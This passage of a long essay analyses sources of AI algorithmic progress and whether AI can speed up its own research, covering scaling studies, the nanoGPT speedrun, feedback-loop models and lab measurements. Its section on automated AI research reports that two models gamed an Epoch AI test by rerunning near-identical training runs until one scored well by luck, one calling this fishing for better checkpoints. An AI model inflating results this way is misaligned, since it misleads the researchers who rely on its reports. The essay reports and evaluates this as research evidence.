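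The other gain that grew with compute came from correcting a mistake in how developers split compute between model size and training text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so on a fixed budget a bigger model means less text. Guidance published in 2020 implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, showed that both should grow about equally, by 3.2 times each. The mistake made little difference in small models, which is partly why nobody noticed it sooner.

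The table shows the gains from these changes at 2023 compute budgets, about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. "Everything else" includes a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their parts for each word. That figure comes from earlier research.

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
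| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total (rounded) | 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

The two large changes multiply to 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300. Measured in doublings, they account for 10.3 of the 11.7 in the total 3,360-fold gain, or 88 percent, even though 1,300 is only 39 percent of 3,360.

### One large idea and steady spending

This result means that a smooth trend can come from a single invention. Suppose researchers had found nothing new after the transformer, while training budgets kept growing about fourfold a year, as they did. Methods would still appear to improve by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with model size, but they would show no improvement over the first transformers.

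Steady progress is therefore weaker evidence for the accumulation view than it seems, because a single large idea can look like a stream of small ones for years if spending grows steadily. For the same reason, forecasters shouldn't treat better methods and bigger budgets as independent sources of growth. If budgets stopped growing, much of the measured improvement in methods would stop too. At a fixed budget of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from better methods since 2012 at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain in hardware that Moore's law would predict over ten years.

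But a large gain can come from a small conceptual step. Researchers had been adding attention, the transformer's method of looking back at earlier words, to LSTM-like networks since 2014. Other parts of the design came from image recognition. The transformer kept attention and dropped those networks' running summary. That looks a lot like the "final assembly" Karpathy described in AlexNet, and a defender of the accumulation view could fairly cite it as an example.

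The study also has serious limits. Its largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about one 60,000th of the number GPT-4 is thought to have, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, objects that the LSTM runs stopped below 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the conclusions about large models depend on extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slopes therefore change the total greatly. Changing the difference between the slopes by 25 percent moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 36,000, and a less favourable version of the same check gives a range of 17 to 2.2 million. The two large changes supplied most of the gain in all these cases, so their share is more reliable than the total.

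Even the 88 percent share of the two large changes could be too high. The reconstructed 3,360 is below the earlier 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. If small discoveries that the study missed explain the whole gap, the share drops to about 72 percent. The share may also be too high because transformers have had years of tuning, while hardly anyone has worked out how best to scale up an LSTM.

The gain from mixture-of-experts models may also be underestimated. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and another of a twentyfold gain at 10<sup>20</sup>, with the gain growing with compute in both. The two estimates disagree badly, but under either one, mixture-of-experts would be a third large idea on the list.

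### Seventy-seven records

The best evidence for small steps comes from a public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as they can. They publish the code for every record, so anyone can see what changed.

METR (2026) reviewed the first 77 records with the help of an AI. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. The average record improved on the previous one by less than 5 percent. METR rated each change by how hard it would be to think of. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adjusting a setting or adapting a known technique, produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain. Measured in doublings, that is 89 percent of the gain, almost the same share that Gundlach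 and colleagues attribute to two large ideas.

The contest did produce larger ideas. METR counts one as a breakthrough: Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's connections, which developers later used in large models such as Kimi K2. Other novel ideas appeared late in the contest, so contestants weren't just working through a list of obvious fixes.

A change that is easy to adopt may still have been hard to discover. One record gained 30 percent mainly by switching to a newly released software library that had taken other engineers a lot of work. Most of the early progress came from catching up with published research. METR attributes a 6.7-fold gain to techniques imported directly from elsewhere, a 3.0-fold gain to adapted techniques, and a 1.6-fold gain to ideas invented for the contest.

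The records also leave out the failures. In May 2026, three Yale students cut the time by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds, after dozens of failed experiments, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026). Progress was not especially smooth either. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), the record reached 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed close to that until July, and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months.

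The contest couldn't have produced another gain as large as the one Gundlach and colleagues describe for the transformer. It started from a transformer, and its rules fix the size of the model, so an idea that helps only in much larger models would never set a record. The two results are compatible to that extent, because the contest compares refinements of a single design, while Gundlach and colleagues compare different designs.

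But they do conflict over how much refinement helps. The study found that several years of improvements to the transformer produced a combined 1.33-fold gain, while the speedrun's contestants achieved a 31-fold gain in under two years. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), found that nearly all of the contestants' gain came from doing fewer calculations rather than using their chips better. The improvements also worked about as well in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

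For 2019 to 2023, the study implies a 2.85-fold gain, while the speedrun's long-run rate implies a 6.77-fold gain. Gundlach suspects that contestants tuned their methods to one test and that some of their tricks won't work in larger models, but also thinks the study probably missed some innovations. Such omissions seem likely, and they are the best reason to think that small changes account for more than 12 percent.

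### Better text

Neither result covers the text that models learn from. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the improvement researchers credit to better algorithms comes from better data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Developers now filter the whole web for useful text and generate more with other models.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining model designs from different years with public text collections from different years. With up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP of compute, better data raised efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, and better designs raised it 3.7-fold. These gains overlapped too. Multiplied together, they would come to 44-fold, but the newest design on the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest design on the oldest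 data.

Improvements in data seem to come more from small steps than from breakthroughs, because they result from a long series of decisions about what to collect and what to throw away. But data quality may matter less in the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to spare for mediocre text, while a large one can take in a lot of it and still learn from the good parts of its data.

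In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses a real example to show how these sources of progress combine. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, Karpathy's program nanochat matched it for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes's rough guess is that cheaper hardware cut the cost 6-fold, better learning methods 5-fold, better use of the chips 2.5-fold and better data 8-fold, which multiply to 600.

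Byrnes concludes that the field has probably found less than a tenfold gain in learning methods since the transformer arrived. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many newer techniques and credits Muon alone with about a twofold gain. It also cites model families whose scores on a test called HellaSwag imply a gain of more than tenfold. Those scores are doubtful evidence, because newer training text may be closer to what HellaSwag tests. Several twofold gains would still exceed Byrnes's limit if they multiplied, but we have seen that they often don't.

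Estimates for the most advanced models are much higher than any of these. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls about 6-fold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reached its higher figure by looking only at how quickly developers can match an ability that others have already demonstrated. In February 2026 Ho's best guess was 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50.

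The controlled experiments at small scale, by contrast, show gains of only about 1.6-fold a year. Part of the difference probably comes from gains that grow with compute, and part from data chosen to suit the tests. Ho isn't convinced that these explain the whole difference. At 10-fold a year, methods would have improved a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' designs aren't that different.

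### Were reasoning models a breakthrough?

Those who think AI's gains came in large steps and those who think they came in small ones can both cite the reasoning models of 2024 as evidence. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, that September. It trained the model by reinforcing reasoning that led to good results.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates the size of the gain from reasoning training. Ho and Arden Berg plotted the test scores of earlier GPT models against their training compute, then worked out how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a set of difficult science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Estimates across several tests and models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with 10 in the middle, although the reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the compute.

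A tenfold gain equals 3.3 doublings, while each component that Gundlach and colleagues replaced gave less than one. By this measure the reasoning models were a large step, though smaller than the transformer, whose estimated 77-fold gain at 2017 budgets equals 6.3 doublings.

In a comparison of two Claude models, about half of the gain came from the training and the other half from letting the model think for longer, which required 10 to 20 times as much output for every answer. About a tenth of the tests showed essentially no improvement, and the benefits were largest in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

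The step is much harder to see in the overall trend. Ho and colleagues combined 38 tests into a single scale of ability. The best model of June 2024 scored 1.81 on this scale, and o1 scored 2.28 when its full version came out that December. Before 2024 the leading score had been rising by 0.35 a year, so the field made about 16 months of progress in six months, which put o1 about ten months ahead of the old trend. In its study of other technologies, AI Impacts counted only jumps of more than ten years.

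The trend may also have sped up before o1 existed. When Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the data, the fit was best with the bend in spring 2024, and progress was nearly twice as fast afterward. I am wary of that date because the same method finds an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that contain none.

The ingredients of reasoning models weren't new. Researchers had used training by trial and error for decades, and since 2022 they had known that models do better when they write out their steps. Millidge attributes the timing to ordinary language models finally becoming good enough. A model has to solve some problems by itself before there is any success to reinforce, so the same training would have done little for GPT-2. If so, reasoning training, like the transformer, gives larger gains at larger scale. Forethought thinks this is likely but says nobody has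 measured it properly.

The reasoning models look like a large step that arrived as the accumulation view would predict. The idea was available, growing budgets made it worth using, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had roughly caught up with o1 using less training compute. That should make us less confident that a large missing piece means a long wait. But the reasoning models could build on abilities that language models already had in a weak form. If continual learning can't start that way, their example gives little reason to expect it soon.

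### An experiment that would separate the views

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI companies often find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and once in a while 10-fold. It takes about thirteen 1.2-fold gains to equal one 10-fold gain, so whether small or large gains contribute more depends on how often each occurs and how well the small ones combine. Companies know these details about their own models but rarely publish them.

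Outsiders could better test whether AI's gains came in large steps or small ones by repeating Gundlach and colleagues' comparison with far more compute. They would train an LSTM, a 2017-style transformer and a current transformer on the same text, with budgets rising from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. If the two transformers stay within a factor of ten of each other while the LSTM falls hundreds of times behind, a few large ideas explain most of the progress. If the gap between the transformers also grows into the hundreds, small changes matter far more than the existing experiments suggest.

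This comparison would be expensive for a university but very cheap for a leading developer. One run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP takes roughly 7,000 hours on a single H100 chip at a realistic speed, or about $25,000 at 2024 rental prices. The full comparison would need dozens of runs, and the LSTM runs would take longer because LSTMs use such chips inefficiently.

The same models could also settle whether growing compute did more than a new idea to determine when reasoning models arrived. Researchers would give each model the same reasoning training and measure how the gain changes with size. If the small models gain almost nothing and the big ones gain a lot, then compute mattered more.

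## Whether AI can speed up the discoveries that remain

The speed argument depended on the assumption that faster computers would bring faster progress towards AGI. Moravec expected computers to take over more of the search for better designs, but for decades people came up with nearly all the ideas, and people don't double in speed every year or two. If AI can do the research itself, more computing power means more research, because a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

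Whether AI can speed up research matters to both sides of the argument. If AGI takes many small steps, its date depends heavily on the pace of research. If AGI depends on one missing discovery, we need to know whether AI can make that kind of discovery, or only do the routine work faster while people look for it.

### A loop with two brakes

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this as a feedback loop in which researchers find better algorithms, these make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find the next algorithms. Many technologies have loops of this kind. For example, engineers have long used computers to design computers. Such a loop keeps speeding up by itself only if it is stronger than whatever slows it down.

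One obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes a year, and each later doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. If each doubling also lets AI do research 1.5 times as fast, the second doubling takes 16 months and the third takes 21, so progress slows even though AI is helping more and more. If each doubling lets AI do research three times as fast, the second takes eight months, the third takes just over five, and in theory an infinite number of doublings would fit into three years. Some limit would stop this acceleration long before infinity, but a few years of it would change the date of AGI a great deal.

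Even if machines did all the research, progress could slow if the problems got harder faster than the machines got better. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research effort. So it doesn't follow that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, which is what the mathematician I. J. Good claimed in 1965.

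The other brake is that researchers have to test their ideas, and testing an idea about AI usually means training a model. If a share *w* of research time goes on waiting for experiments, and AI does everything else *s* times as fast, the overall pace rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*)

If half the time is waiting, researchers who think infinitely fast only double the pace.

| Share of time spent waiting | Other work 4 times as fast | Other work 10 times as fast | Other work infinitely fast |
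|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 2.5 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 5% | 3.5 times | 6.9 times | 20 times |

Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark conceded to a reader of his newsletter, Import AI, that the objection might be right.

The table is probably too pessimistic in treating the experiments as fixed. A better researcher might learn from one experiment what others learn from ten, or find a cheaper test. But AI researchers also run on chips, so they compete with the experiments for compute. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to the final training of its models. If a company moved half of its chips from experiments to AI researchers, it would have many more ideas but less compute to test them.

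### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities to get the strength of the loop:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

If the product of these quantities is above 1, progress speeds up without any growth in staff or chips. The estimate sets the first quantity at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Doubling a model's effective compute has added about 4.5 points. Each 4.5-point gain therefore requires doubling research effort, or about 15 percent more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching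 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

The real figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made programmers any faster. In early 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at 9 percent per point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

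Even a loop that weak more than doubles the effect of each improvement, because each one leads to others worth 56 percent as much, and those lead to others in turn. But the chain of improvements dies out unless people keep adding staff and chips.

This conclusion depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold annual gain from better algorithms, while Anson Ho of Epoch AI guessed tenfold. They also think a fourfold productivity gain is very likely too high. The table shows the loop's strength with other values if research inputs still triple each year.

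| Gain in research productivity | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |

One of the four combinations is above the threshold. The loop's strength has probably been rising too. If half of the fourfold gain came in the last four of those 16 points, the recent figure would be about 19 percent a point instead of 9. But research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months. If so, the company is putting in far more effort for the progress it gets, which would weaken the loop. The loop was probably not self-sustaining in mid-2026, but we can't be very confident of that.

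### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. An October securities filing put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90 percent. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Code is only one part of research, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The fourfold estimate comes from a March poll of 130 research staff, who compared their output with what they would have produced without AI. In August the company judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By November, METR estimated that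 the speedup was about twofold.

The eightfold, fourfold and less-than-twofold figures can all be true because they measure different things. If AI makes staff four times as fast but research as a whole less than twice as fast, the waiting-time formula implies that at least a third of research time is spent on things AI doesn't speed up. The staff may also have overestimated their speedup, since people are not very good at guessing how long a task would have taken without help.

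In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, by which Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading a task roughly means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it.

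According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was.

The company used its own model to grade its own model, which is a reason for caution even if nobody intended to bias the result. The jump from 1 to 26 percent may also look more sudden than it was. A task counts as led by AI once it crosses a threshold between two levels, and many tasks can cross it at around the same time after improving only slightly. Most importantly, the index doesn't show how much each task contributes to progress. If a few decisions about what to try next matter more than thousands of routine jobs, AI could lead most of the work without determining how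 fast progress happens.

Anthropic takes the accumulation view in its essay, writing that AI "is rarely advanced by 'eureka!' moments" and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says Claude does this kind of work well, but grants that more compute and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher. Further progress would then need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the transformer.

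Anthropic has tried to measure that judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and had them suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for the best model of April 2026. The increase is real evidence that the models' judgement is improving, but the 64 percent doesn't show that they outperform human researchers in general, because Anthropic chose moments when the human had done badly.

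### With a score and without one

AI agents do best when somebody gives them a number to improve. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make the code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

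Agents also did well on the AI safety problem of using a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

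AI agents can run out of ideas even when they have a score to improve. In METR's tests on the nanoGPT speedrun, agents found improvements cheaply at first but gained little more after a few thousand dollars per run. Improvements made by people cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training method and compared the results with a recent human method that neither had seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each of the two models had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent ignoring how much its method slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method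 didn't improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until one came out well by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Researchers can't delegate much if they have to check everything. Two newer models didn't match the human method even though they had probably seen it in their training text, so the difficulty lies partly in carrying out an idea as well as having one.

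The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, and many human attempts at new training methods fail. A fairer test would give several human teams the same 3,000 hours and count how many succeeded.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research with no score to work toward. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles what a model expects. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use, and chips for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They rated one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both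 clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They read the literature, repaired broken servers and ran hundreds of experiments. They didn't get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted they would. Their first ideas were also sensible and resembled the researchers' own.

The two agents made poor decisions when their ideas didn't work immediately. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. An AI reviewer rejected every draft, for many of the reasons the human experts later gave, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way, except that it spent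 the whole budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders were also, as they acknowledge, already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Neither study used the best research tool available to Anthropic's staff. Kirgis and colleagues point out that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may also explain some of its poor result in Epoch AI's test.

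Newer models have not clearly overcome these problems. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that neither those two models nor four others did Epoch AI's own work to the standard it expects of an employee. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported that five models fell short of the target that month on 25 machine-learning research problems, with 12 hours for each problem.

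### When a computer can check the answer

Mathematics shows how fast AI can make discoveries when little slows it down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, for a total of 880,000 hours of work, or about a hundred years of nonstop work for a single agent.

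This is the strongest example for the speed argument, because a large amount of computing produced a discovery within days. It is less clear how much of the idea came from the AI. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

A result from November is closer to AI research because it is an algorithm. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the cheapest set of links that connects a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. This is strong evidence that AI can do more than make small adjustments to existing ideas.

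A proof can establish that an algorithm for networks is correct and fast, but the only way to find out whether a new training method produces a more capable model is to train one. That takes compute, and the result depends partly on luck. If 10,000 agents each test a useless method, and the test has a 1 percent false positive rate, they will report about a hundred discoveries that aren't real. Proof checkers avoid this problem because a false proof can't pass by chance. Adding agents therefore helps much more in mathematics than in a field where each promising result needs another expensive experiment.

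AI research includes some work that is easy to check and some that is not. Checking whether a change makes code run faster is almost as easy as checking a proof, but testing a design for the next large model may take months and a large share of a company's chips. AI's results in mathematics are good evidence that it will enormously speed up the easily checked work, and weaker evidence that it will do the same for the rest.

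AI could also speed up its own improvement without getting much closer to AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that most jobs require. Self-improvement needs only the narrow ones, so it could produce systems that are extraordinary at programming and mathematics but still poor at management or laboratory science. The researchers think this kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term, though a narrow system might discover something that makes AI better at everything, such as a way to learn from very few examples.

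### Algorithms that have to wait for chips

Even a perfect AI researcher might find algorithms that nobody has the compute to use. The idea of effective compute assumes that better algorithms and more compute simply multiply:

capability = algorithms × compute

But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the model, so some of the largest gains have not worked like this. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme alternative:

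capability = (algorithms or compute, whichever is smaller) × compute

Suppose compute stays at 100 units. Improving algorithms from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving them again, from 100 to 1,000, adds nothing. If compute then rises to 1,000, capability jumps to 1,000,000, because there are now enough chips to make use of the better algorithms. In this case, AI that automated all algorithm research would produce a burst of progress, which would then stall until the next data centre was built.

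Cunningham and colleagues also give a good reason to doubt that the real limit is so strict. Developers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected more chips every year and looked for methods that would use them. University researchers, who have few chips, often look for ways to do more with small training runs. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed amount of compute might do the same. The nanoGPT speedrun is some evidence for this, since contestants made large gains without changing the model's size.

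Compute won't stay fixed either, because more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips. This second loop is slower than the first, since chip factories and power stations take years to build. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Measurements that would settle it

Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate about AI speeding up its own development rests on much less reliable data than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve that data. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, with equal staff and compute for experiments. After a few months, it could compare how much each team had reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. This would directly measure how much additional research each point of capability produces, which is the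 least certain of the three quantities in the loop.

The company could also vary the compute. If teams with twice as many AI researchers and the same number of chips hardly move faster, experiments are the bottleneck, and the date of AGI depends mostly on how quickly people build data centres. If they move nearly twice as fast, the date depends mostly on how many AI researchers a company can run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simpler test: ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers' estimates may be poor, but outsiders don't currently have them.

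Researchers could test each AI-discovered improvement on models of several sizes to see whether its benefits have to wait for more chips. Companies could also publish how much they spend on staff, on experiments and on running AI systems that do research, and how quickly each is growing. Outsiders have almost no data on spending to run these AI systems. Epoch AI has started a separate list of more than sixty AI research tasks, rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

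None of these would show much about large discoveries, which are too rare to measure in a few months. For those, companies would have to record who or what had each important idea and how much compute it saved. If AI systems produced most of the 1.2-fold gains but none of the 10-fold ones, people who think AGI needs a breakthrough would have good reason to think that when AGI arrives still depends on human researchers.
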